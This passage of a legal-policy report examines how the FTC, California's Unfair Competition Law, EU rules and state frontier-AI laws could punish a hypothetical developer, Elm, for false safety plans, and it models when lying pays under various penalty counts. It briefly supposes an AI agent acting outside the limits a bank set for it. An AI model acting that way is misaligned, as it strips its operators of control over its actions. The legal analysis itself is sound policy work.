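Ball's draft leaves false safety plans to the general law on deception. Whether Elm broke that law by skipping its promised biological test depends on how its customers would have understood the promise and whether the promise would have affected their choices.

### The FTC's test

The FTC (1983) explained how it applies the law in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee that drew on earlier cases. To call a practice deceptive, the agency must find a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or conduct must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

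The agency doesn't need to find a customer who was deceived by the claim. Federal courts have repeatedly held that it also doesn't need to prove the company meant to deceive anyone, so a company can break the law through an honest mistake.

A statement is deceptive only if it misleads people who interpret it reasonably. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can still use the name. The FTC does consider a claim deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and it judges the overall impression rather than each sentence separately. Listerine's label, for example, had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. The FTC found that the label implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. Fine print often fails to correct a misleading headline, so an announcement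 that calls a model safe might be deceptive even if the developer includes an accurate caveat deep in a long model report.

The FTC generally ignores puffery, because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. But when the seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was mere puffery, it lost, because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. Honest opinions are usually safe too, if consumers understand where they come from and how far they can be trusted. But the agency generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, since people are entitled to rely on experts. A developer knows far more about its model than its readers do, so it probably can't defend "we believe this model is safe to release" by calling it an opinion.

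### Evidence for factual claims

A company needs evidence for an objective claim before it makes the claim. In its policy on advertising substantiation, the FTC reasons that such a claim implies the company has a reasonable basis for it. A company that lacks that basis is deceiving people even if the claim turns out to be true. Evidence it gathers afterwards may persuade the agency not to sue, but doesn't undo the violation.

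If a company mentions its evidence, as in "tests prove", it must have at least that evidence. If it doesn't mention any, the FTC decides how much it needs by considering, among other things, how much harm a false claim would do, what the evidence would cost and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. For claims about catastrophic risk, the possible harm is a reason to require a lot of evidence. Expert opinion gives less guidance, since experts haven't agreed on which tests are good enough.

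Under this rule, the FTC can demand a developer's evidence and show that it doesn't support what the developer published. That is much easier than proving that a model is dangerous, which could take years of expert argument.

### California's three branches

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A company can break it in any one of these three ways, which the judges considered in turn in the Ninth Circuit's *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc.* (2018), a dispute over chocolate and child labour. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.)

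The "fraudulent" branch is close to the FTC's test and covers statements that are likely to deceive the public.

Under the "unlawful" branch, a business practice violates the UCL if it violates some other law. If a statute required Elm to publish its test results and Elm didn't, the attorney general could rely on that breach without showing that the omission deceived anyone. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, and a violation of that ban might support a UCL claim unless a court decided that the legislature meant SB 53's penalties to be the only ones. An "unlawful" claim fails if the defendant didn't break the other law. In *Hodsdon*, the plaintiff relied on another consumer statute, and the claim failed because the Ninth Circuit found that Mars had not violated that statute.

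California courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Some ask whether a practice is immoral, unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers, while others require a close link to a policy the legislature has declared. The Ninth Circuit gives the example of a grocery chain that closed a shop and kept the lease so that no competitor could move in. The plaintiffs invoked a statute on urban blight, but a California court thought one empty building was too remote from the statute's purpose. A law on safety plans would give plaintiffs a declared policy to cite, but only against conduct close to what the law addresses.

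Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and federal law defines them more precisely. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The test doesn't depend on what the company said, so in theory the FTC could use it against a reckless release. But the FTC would have to show that the release was likely to injure people, which would be difficult if the evidence pointed only to a small chance of a disaster.

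### Tests, safeguards and promises

Suppose Elm writes in its model report, "Outside biologists tested this model before release." If they didn't, this is the easiest kind of case to prove, because the sentence is a specific claim about the past that Elm's records or the biologists can show to be false. If the biologists had one afternoon with an early version of the model, the sentence is literally true but may still give a false impression. The FTC might then need a survey or expert testimony to show what readers understood.

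Elm also writes, "Our filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons." Elm must have tests that support this figure before it publishes it. If it tested only simple requests in English, but its customers would take the claim to cover disguised requests too, the tests don't support the claim. The FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which settled in 2025. According to Laura Kim, a consumer protection lawyer at Covington, the company advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent accurate" when independent testing showed a much lower rate.

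Elm would face less legal risk if it dropped the number and called its filters "robust", because the word has no agreed definition. But a reader could reasonably assume that Elm had tested the filters, and if it hadn't, the claim would lack a reasonable basis.

A promise is harder to judge because it concerns the future. Elm writes, "If a model reaches our danger threshold, we will delay its release until stronger safeguards are ready." If Elm never meant to do this, it misrepresented its intention at the time, which courts treat as a fact. Proving this would probably take internal messages or a whistleblower.

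If Elm meant the promise and later changed its mind, the law is less clear. The FTC lists failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, but the cases it cites involve things a seller owed to its own buyers, such as prompt delivery or a refund. Elm doesn't owe a delay to any particular customer. A better argument is that once Elm decided to ignore the sentence, it no longer described the company's policy, yet Elm left it on its website. Elm could avoid that charge by changing the plan first, as long as it didn't hide the change.

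### General commitments

Elm's plan opens with "We are committed to building AI safely for everyone." No test result could prove this false, and on its own it is probably puffery. Courts have considered many such statements in lawsuits over corporate responsibility, and they usually separate a company's factual claims from its aspirations.

In *Barber v. Nestlé USA, Inc.* (Central District of California, 2015), buyers of Fancy Feast cat food sued because forced labour may have produced some of its seafood. They pointed to eight statements in Nestlé's corporate documents, including a rule that suppliers must "under no circumstances" use forced labour. The judge dismissed the case. He thought the rule set out what Nestlé expected of suppliers. He also thought no reasonable consumer who read the documents in context would believe that all suppliers complied, since Nestlé admitted in the same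 documents that some did not yet do so. A developer that writes about its aims and openly admits its shortcomings would have a similar defence.

The D.C. Court of Appeals was more sympathetic to the plaintiff in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024). Coca-Cola had said that it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material by 2030. It had also made vaguer statements about creating a "more sustainable" future. Earth Island, an environmental group, alleged that the company was not taking the steps needed to reach its targets. The trial judge dismissed Coca-Cola's statements as aspirations, but the appeal judges revived the suit. They reasoned that someone who announces a goal implies that they intend to take steps that could achieve it. They also held that several statements can mislead in combination, and that a jury should usually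 decide what counts as puffery.

Coca-Cola argued that its statements described its corporate ethos, not its products. The D.C. Court of Appeals rejected this argument too. California's Supreme Court had similarly held in *Kasky v. Nike* that factual statements about conditions in suppliers' factories could be commercial speech.

However, the court was applying the District of Columbia's broad consumer statute, and it decided only that the case could continue, not that Coca-Cola had deceived anyone. It accepted that consumers might dismiss such talk as "vacuous corporate jargon". The two cases can also be reconciled, because Nestlé's own documents admitted that practice fell short of the goal, while Earth Island alleged that Coca-Cola was hardly trying. Elm's opening sentence would therefore be riskier if Elm had disbanded its safety team the month before.

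### Silence about a bad result

Suppose Elm runs ten tests and publishes nine. In the tenth, its model gives a novice useful help with making a pathogen. If Elm also writes that its testing found "no serious biological risk", it is telling a half-truth, and the FTC could treat the omission as deceptive.

Silence can also mislead because of the circumstances. The FTC gives the example of a dealer who sells a late-model used car at close to its list price. Some buyers will assume that the car was never used in a way that would seriously reduce its value, so the dealer must tell them if it was. But the agency accepts that an omission isn't deceptive merely because the missing information would have helped consumers. If Elm said nothing about biology, it would probably argue that customers had no reason to infer anything from its silence.

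That argument has worked for food companies. The plaintiff in *Hodsdon* said he would not have bought Mars chocolate, or would have paid less, if the label had disclosed that child or slave labour might have produced the cocoa. The Ninth Circuit called the labour practices reprehensible but upheld the dismissal of his case. It held that Mars had no duty to disclose them on the label, because they were not a physical defect affecting the chocolate's central function and did not make it unsafe. The Ninth Circuit (2018) later applied the same rule to Costco's shrimp.

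The First Circuit reached the same outcome under Massachusetts law in *Tomasella v. Nestlé USA, Inc.* (2020), a suit against Nestlé, Mars and Hershey. The law firm Proskauer's *First Circuit Affirms No Duty to Disclose Upstream Labor Abuses* explains that the judges treated the companies' silence as a "pure omission", which can't support a deception claim. Winton (2022) reviewed the chocolate and seafood cases and found that they had "consistently failed".

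Elm's position is somewhat weaker than Mars's. Child labour affects how a chocolate bar is made, whereas the ability to help with a pathogen is a property of the model that Elm sells. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a seller must disclose a safety hazard unrelated to the product's central function. Such a duty would help a customer whose chatbot might endanger him, but it is unclear whether it would help when the danger is to strangers.

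A law requiring safety plans could make such claims harder to bring. The Central District of California dismissed *Barber* mainly because California already required large retailers and manufacturers to publish what they do, if anything, about slavery in their supply chains. The court concluded that the legislature had decided how much companies must tell consumers, and that courts shouldn't require more. A developer that published the minimum required by an AI law could make the same argument. The court saw no reason to protect false statements in this way. A legislature could limit the problem by stating in its law that other duties remain intact.

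The FTC can sometimes require companies to disclose information because withholding it is unfair, even if it isn't deceptive. For example, it made home insulation sellers disclose their products' results on a specified test because buyers had no standard measure for comparing them. Regulators don't yet have an equivalent measure for a model's catastrophic risk.

### Would a chatbot customer care?

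Materiality is the hardest part of a case about catastrophic risk, but the FTC's presumptions help the enforcer. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety. It also doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are sensible. A safety claim can therefore be material because a customer would refuse to fund a reckless company, even if cancelling her subscription makes nobody safer.

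These presumptions suit advertisements better than safety plans. The FTC justifies its presumption about express claims by quoting the Supreme Court's observation that a business willing to advertise something presumably believes that consumers are interested in it. A company that publishes a plan because a statute requires it has shown no such belief. A duty to publish gives enforcers more specific statements to check, but it weakens one reason for thinking that customers care about those statements. The agency's leading example of a safety claim also involves a danger to buyers, since Firestone's tyres could endanger the people who bought them, whereas a biological weapon would mostly kill people who weren't the AI company's customers.

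A company can also rebut the presumptions. Elm might produce website records showing that almost none of its subscribers had opened the plan, and a survey in which subscribers said they chose Elm for price and quality. Such answers would be plausible, since subscribers have little self-interested reason to pay more for a safer product.

But courts have not assumed that customers care only about themselves. In *Hodsdon*, the Ninth Circuit assumed without deciding that child labour was material to people buying chocolate. The D.C. Court of Appeals accepted, at least at the start of the case, survey evidence that 47% of consumers wanted to buy from environmentally conscious retailers. An enforcer could commission a similar survey asking AI subscribers whether they would switch to a competitor if they learned that their provider had skipped a promised weapons test. Asking whether they care about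 safety would prove little, since nearly everyone would say yes.

Some customers care about safety for more selfish reasons. A bank that lets AI agents move money needs to know whether a model ever acts outside its limits, and its technical staff may read the model report. The FTC judges a statement aimed at a specialised audience by how that audience would understand it. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child also care about direct harm, which is the main concern of the state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in 2026. Biological weapons are a harder subject for a consumer case than either of these risks.

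Elm would face the greatest legal risk if it had advertised its model's safety. If its home page called the model the safest available and linked to the plan, this marketing would be good evidence that customers cared about safety. Ordinary deception law might not cover a false detail that appeared only in a document required by law. Congress could close that gap by treating a false plan the same way Ball's draft treats a missing one.

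### Were the 2023 commitments already enforceable?

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could already enforce them. Press coverage had stressed that the commitments were voluntary, and critics had wanted something enforceable.

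The argument is that a company can break the law by making a voluntary promise to consumers and then failing to keep it. It doesn't matter whether the promise appears in a contract, a blog post or a public forum. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules on transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. At least two of the commitments AI companies made in 2023 seemed specific enough to enforce immediately. The companies had agreed to test their systems internally and externally for a list of risks, and to report publicly what the systems could and couldn't do. Several had repeated their commitments on their own websites, which makes it easier to treat the commitments as statements to customers.

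*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* concedes that many of the promises were vague or concerned future actions, with words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" that gave the companies leeway. It also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges had rarely ruled on the agency's theory. The comparison with privacy is also imperfect because a false privacy promise may lead someone to hand over her own data, while few people chose a chatbot because its developer had promised the White House to test for biological risks. The argument is good against a company that claimed to have run tests and hadn't, but much weaker against one that ran poor tests or fell short on something it had called a priority.

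### The European rule on codes of conduct

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 deals with broken commitments more explicitly. A company misleads consumers if it says in its marketing that a code of conduct binds it and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. Elm's general commitment to safety would not qualify, but its promise to delay a release would if an outsider could check whether the model had reached the threshold.

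Under the directive's version of materiality, the breach must also be likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Elm could also argue that a plan it wrote for itself isn't a code of conduct. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, looks closer to what the drafters had in mind, at least for companies that advertise their signatures. For a company's own plan, an enforcer could use the directive's general ban on misleading practices, which covers false information about the extent of a trader's commitments.

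The EU has since adopted stricter rules for environmental promises. The rules took effect in September 2026 and require a company that advertises its future environmental performance to have a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and to have an independent expert check the plan regularly. They don't cover promises about AI safety.

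## Who can enforce the rules, and are the penalties large enough?

A developer that publishes a false safety plan might pay nothing or billions of dollars, depending mostly on who sues and how the court counts violations. After a first deception, the FTC can usually do little more than order the company to stop, while most state attorneys general can ask for money straight away.

### What the FTC can demand and order

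Federal law lets the FTC investigate a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, and management" (FTC, 2025). The agency often starts with a letter asking for documents. To compel an answer, it issues a civil investigative demand, which a court can enforce like a subpoena. A company may ask the agency to cancel or narrow the demand, but Scully and Keegan (2017), in *IAPP Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement*, note that few do, probably because the request makes a private investigation public. In Elm's case, the FTC could demand its contracts with the outside biologists, its test records and the messages in which managers decided to skip the test.

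The FTC can also order companies to file reports even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies with consumer chatbots, asking about child safety, data handling and how they make money, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). It could use the same power to request unredacted safety plans from frontier developers.

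Most FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding terms, typically for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. If a company won't settle, the FTC can bring the case before an administrative law judge, whose decision the company can appeal to the commissioners and then to the courts. In some circumstances the agency can instead ask a federal court for an injunction. A judge could order Elm to withdraw a false claim, and perhaps to keep evidence for future claims. Ordering a model off the market because its developer misdescribed a test would be a much bigger step, and a judge would probably want proof that the model was dangerous.

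### Why the first violation is usually free

Congress set civil penalties for breaking FTC orders and rules, but not for violating Section 5 itself. A company that deceives its customers for the first time therefore gets an order, and it pays a penalty only if it breaks that order. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025. Facebook paid the FTC's record penalty of $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier order.

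For decades the agency worked around this gap. When it asked a court for an injunction, it also asked the judge to make the company refund its customers or give up its profits. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a trial judge had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that the power to seek an injunction didn't include a power to seek money. The FTC can still get refunds, but more slowly, because it must first win a final order, then sue and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company can also agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did when it agreed to pay $193,000 over claims that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

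The one other exception is that the FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already condemned in a fully litigated order against someone else. This power is little help with safety plans, because the agency's AI cases have concerned other kinds of claims.

Congress can close the gap with standard wording that treats any breach of the new law as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, as it did in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The FTC can then sue for refunds without first winning an order, and can seek penalties for a first breach if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. Ball's draft makes a breach an unfair or deceptive practice and mentions civil penalties, but unless the enacted text also treats a breach as a rule violation, Elm could argue that it owes nothing for its first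 breach.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can usually subpoena a company before they sue it, and most can seek penalties for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under it, so a developer can't avoid enforcement by staying on good terms with one official.

In May 2026 Colorado passed SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Breaking it counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. It replaced a 2024 statute that xAI had challenged in federal court with the Justice Department's support. On 27 April, before the replacement passed, the court told the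 attorney general not to enforce the old statute or any amendment to it until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled, according to PPC Land.

When a law sets a maximum penalty per violation, the total depends on what counts as one violation. Colorado's consumer law counts each consumer or transaction separately. California's statute doesn't define a violation, so judges have decided case by case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard false statements, however many that person heard. A lower court later suggested that, for newspaper advertisements, the count should be based on the people who read or responded to them.

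Penalties charged for each violation can add up to very large sums. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had charged $1,250, half the maximum, for each deceptive communication. The appeal court removed about $42 million for sales conversations because the state hadn't shown what the sales staff said.

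Elm would argue that it published one safety plan and so committed one violation. The attorney general would want to count one violation for each Californian who used the product. A judge who followed the newspaper case might count only the people who had opened the plan, who could be very few.

### Private lawsuits

Private parties, including customers, can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Many state laws let customers sue, with conditions. California voters narrowed the UCL in 2004, so a private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" because of the violation.

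The state's Supreme Court has interpreted this fairly generously. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), it held that people who bought locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they wouldn't otherwise have bought them, even though the locks worked. A subscriber who chose Elm because of its promised biological test could make the same argument. But she would have to show that she relied on the promise, and few subscribers will have read it. Someone who used the free version has probably lost no money.

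Private plaintiffs who win under California's Unfair Competition Law can get only an injunction and some of their money back, not damages or civil penalties.

### When lying pays

As with Dogwood's false figure, a company can expect to profit from a false safety plan when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose Elm's next model will bring in $40 million a month. Running the promised biological test and fixing any problems it finds would delay the release by three months. Elm would therefore gain $120 million by skipping the test and reporting that outside biologists found nothing worrying. Assume it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught.

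Under a law that caps penalties at $1 million per violation, such as California's SB 53, the expected penalty for this lie is $100,000. Even if Elm were certain to get caught, the penalty would be less than one day's revenue from the new model. To deter Elm, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion.

Counting by user changes the result completely. Elm has 10 million users, of whom perhaps 1.2 million live in California and 170,000 in Colorado.

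| How the court counts | Maximum penalty | Expected cost to Elm |
|---|---|---|
| One violation, capped at $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 12,000 Californians who opened the report, at $2,500 each | $30 million | $3 million |
| All 1.2 million California users, at $2,500 each | $3 billion | $300 million |
| All 170,000 Colorado users, at $20,000 each | $3.4 billion | $340 million |

Only the last two figures exceed $120 million, and no judge has to impose the maximum. California law requires judges to consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the state and federal constitutions both forbid excessive fines. If the judge limited the penalty to the $302 million that Johnson & Johnson paid, lying would still be profitable unless Elm's chance of getting caught was above about 40%.

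The chance of getting caught is therefore as important as the fine. If protecting whistleblowers raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter Elm would fall from $1.2 billion to $240 million. Making Elm hand over only its $120 million gain would not be enough in either case, because Elm would return the money only when caught and would still profit on average.

A scandal would also damage Elm's reputation. If investors value the company at $20 billion and a scandal would reduce that by 5%, Elm would lose $1 billion. At a 10% chance of scandal, the expected loss is $100 million, nearly as much as the gain from lying. Investors who bought shares because of a false statement may also sue under securities law. Their case is in some ways easier than customers', since they can point to a fall in the share price and don't have to explain why a statement about pathogens would matter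 to a chatbot subscriber.

But a scandal may not cost that much. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, which suggests that customers and business partners added little punishment of their own. Pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with the polluter, and an engineered epidemic would likewise mostly hurt people who don't do business with the AI company. However, a bank that relies on an AI agent has good reason to leave the company if it made false claims about whether the agent obeys its limits.

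### Staff and political control

The FTC had about 1,300 employees at the start of 2025 and planned to cut that to about 1,100. They handle mergers, scams, privacy and false advertising across most of the economy. The agency can hire outside experts for a trial, but it also needs expertise to choose which safety claims to investigate.

The FTC's AI cases so far have needed fairly little technical expertise. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, list actions over a detector of AI-written text, a "robot lawyer", facial recognition, weapons scanners and the earnings buyers could expect from a conversational AI product. In each case, fairly ordinary evidence could show whether the product did what the company claimed. None required the FTC to judge a test for biological weapons. State attorneys general also have limited technical expertise, though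 they can pool their staff in joint cases.

The agency has also lost its legal independence. From 1914, Congress allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without alleging any of these, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It found the restriction unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners (the law firm Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026).

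A president can now fire FTC commissioners who sue a developer he favours, or who refuse to sue one he dislikes. The agency also has no members from the opposing party. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that this leaves nobody inside who can criticise or vouch for its decisions. Moriarty advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC under President Biden, so he isn't neutral, but the point would hold under any president.

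Two recent decisions show how much enforcement depends on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its own 2024 consent order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. It later cited the cancellation as evidence that it avoids burdening innovation. In the other case, the agency referred a complaint to the Justice Department against Snap, whose chatbot allegedly advised children on hiding alcohol and drugs. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the chairman, dissented. He wrote that the complaint rested on a misreading of Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. That complaint is secret, but several states brought public cases against Snap for calling the chatbot safe, and Moriarty considers those a straightforward use of deception law.

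State attorneys general are political too, and voters elect most of them. But no president can fire them, and a developer would have to win over a great many of them to avoid enforcement by any state.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs

Two days after *Slaughter*, the FTC published its proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which both remaining commissioners approved. Trump's December 2025 order, part of his campaign against state AI laws, had set a March deadline for the statement.

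The FTC begins its argument with advertising. It quotes xAI calling Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". From many such phrases it concludes that AI companies have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to give users the best output the technology allows. The agency argues that consumers believe these promises, citing a figure that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal therefore probably deceives its customers. The FTC's example is a developer that makes its model distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

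As in any deception case, the company's motive doesn't matter, whether it is profit, ideology, public pressure or obedience to a state law. Ordinary hallucinations (false answers that result from the technology's limits) are not deceptive in themselves, but a company could deceive people about how often they happen. A company may steer its model if it clearly tells users that it is doing so. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice in the terms of service is not enough, and that the notice must be more prominent the further the model departs from what users expect.

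As Moriarty stresses, the theory concerns what companies claim about their models and doesn't make political opinions in a chatbot's answers illegal. A company could sell an openly left-wing chatbot. But the FTC thinks every AI company has already implied that its chatbot isn't left-wing.

Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, thinks the agency is right that hidden objectives can deceive people but wrong about how to prove it. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) applies the agency's 1983 test. Sayyed regards much of the quoted marketing as puffery and says the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence of what each company's customers understood. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train their models. The FTC also concedes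 that AI systems normally pursue several objectives and that users often expect this, so it has to explain which undisclosed objectives are deceptive.

Sayyed also objects that many questions have no accurate answer to distort. If someone asks for advice about her marriage, the FTC can't identify the best output and measure how far the model's answer differs from it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that xAI sells "unfiltered" answers while Anthropic sells safe ones, which suggests that customers know these products have different aims. They also object on free speech grounds and imagine the FTC ordering newspapers to carry a notice whenever the agency thought their reporting put ideology before accuracy. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading advertisements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

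### Could the FTC override Colorado's law?

Colorado's SB 26-189 is the FTC's main example of a dangerous state law. The agency reasons that a developer facing liability for discriminatory results will distort accurate outputs to avoid it, and that hiding the distortion deceives customers. Because a state can't require what federal law forbids, the FTC says Section 5 implicitly overrides any conflicting state law, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) explains.

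This argument is weak because, by the FTC's own account, a company that tells its users what it is doing hasn't deceived them. A developer can therefore adjust its model for Colorado, disclose the change, and obey both laws. Sayyed and Moriarty both make this point, although they served at the FTC under chairs of different parties. The agency is left with the theory that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of Section 5. Ferguson called that kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

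The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, challenges the assumption about consumers. It sees no evidence that they expect an AI system to ignore discrimination law, and thinks they may reasonably expect the opposite. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests a better argument for the FTC, which is that a law like Colorado's may push developers to make changes they would find hard to describe fully to users. But requiring changes that are hard to explain is not the same as requiring developers to deceive users.

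The comment period on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal. A final version would tell companies how the agency reads Section 5 of the FTC Act, but it would not bind them or displace any state law. Judges would decide for themselves what Section 5 requires and whether it displaces state law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

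### What the proposal would mean for safety restrictions

Developers deliberately make their models less helpful with some requests, and the FTC's theory could also cover this practice. The proposal makes two exceptions. A company may block content that is "clearly and unequivocally" outside First Amendment protection, and it may limit outputs for cybersecurity.

Neither exception clearly covers biology. Much of the information that would help someone make a biological weapon is in textbooks and journals, and publishing it is usually protected speech. If a user asks Elm's model how to grow a particular virus and it refuses, she knows she hasn't got an answer. But Elm might instead train the model to give users who seem suspicious a vague or subtly wrong answer, so they can't tell where the filter begins. That fits the FTC's description of steering quite well, since the user asked for accurate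 information and Elm designed the model to give her something worse.

Sayyed argues that a hidden safety restriction and a hidden political one are formally the same, and that the FTC should treat them alike unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. Such evidence may well exist for weapons, because most people would probably expect a chatbot to withhold instructions for making them. A virologist who pays for the product and gets secretly degraded answers to legitimate questions has a stronger complaint.

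Elm could protect itself by disclosing the restriction. Few customers would see a disclosure that appears only in its safety plan, so the FTC might treat it like a notice in the terms of service. A sentence in the product saying that Elm limits answers about dangerous biology would protect Elm better, and it wouldn't tell an attacker how the filter works. Sayyed wants the final statement to confirm that safety training and refusals are lawful if they match a company's disclosed policies. This would give developers a reason to publish those policies even where no statute requires it.

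The preemption theory doesn't apply to laws that only require safety plans, because publishing a plan doesn't change what a model produces. A state law requiring models to refuse certain requests would be more open to a preemption challenge, though a developer could again tell its users about the restriction.

A future FTC could also use the theory to enforce safety claims. Spencer Fane warns that a more interventionist administration could adopt the same reasoning for opposite ends. If marketing a chatbot as an expert implies that nobody has distorted its answers, then marketing it as "safe" might imply that the developer has tested it for serious dangers. The FTC would have to address its own decision in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. Its staff had argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners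 rejected this argument because it would stretch the law on omissions almost without limit, and treated the company's silence as unfair rather than deceptive. That decision concerned a company's silence about a danger, whereas a developer that advertises its model's safety has made a claim.

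## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. An enforcer there can now challenge a false plan without having to argue about what a chatbot's marketing led customers to believe. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose the same core duties, mostly from 1 January 2027. Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws look intentionally coordinated, with California supplying the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A draft federal bill closely follows the three states' rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

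### Which companies and which risks

Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), only large frontier developers must publish a safety plan. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds.

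Ball's draft counts research spending instead of revenue. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no product to sell, could train an enormous model without having to publish a safety plan under any of the three state laws.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers. California's attorney general might pursue a smaller one through the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law.

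A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The laws list the usual four causes, but a cyberattack or serious crime counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the gang is supervising it, so on a literal reading the attack falls outside that part of the definition, however much the model helped.

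### What they must publish and report

The table assumes a large frontier developer.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties; 1 January 2028 for the plan and the audit |
| Safety plan | Describes the company's approach to ten topics; yearly review | Covers the same topics "in detail"; yearly review | As in California |
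| Model report | No later than the model's release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Duty to follow the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on false statements | Yes, with a good-faith exception | Same | Same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No section on whistleblowers | Protects safety staff |
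| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
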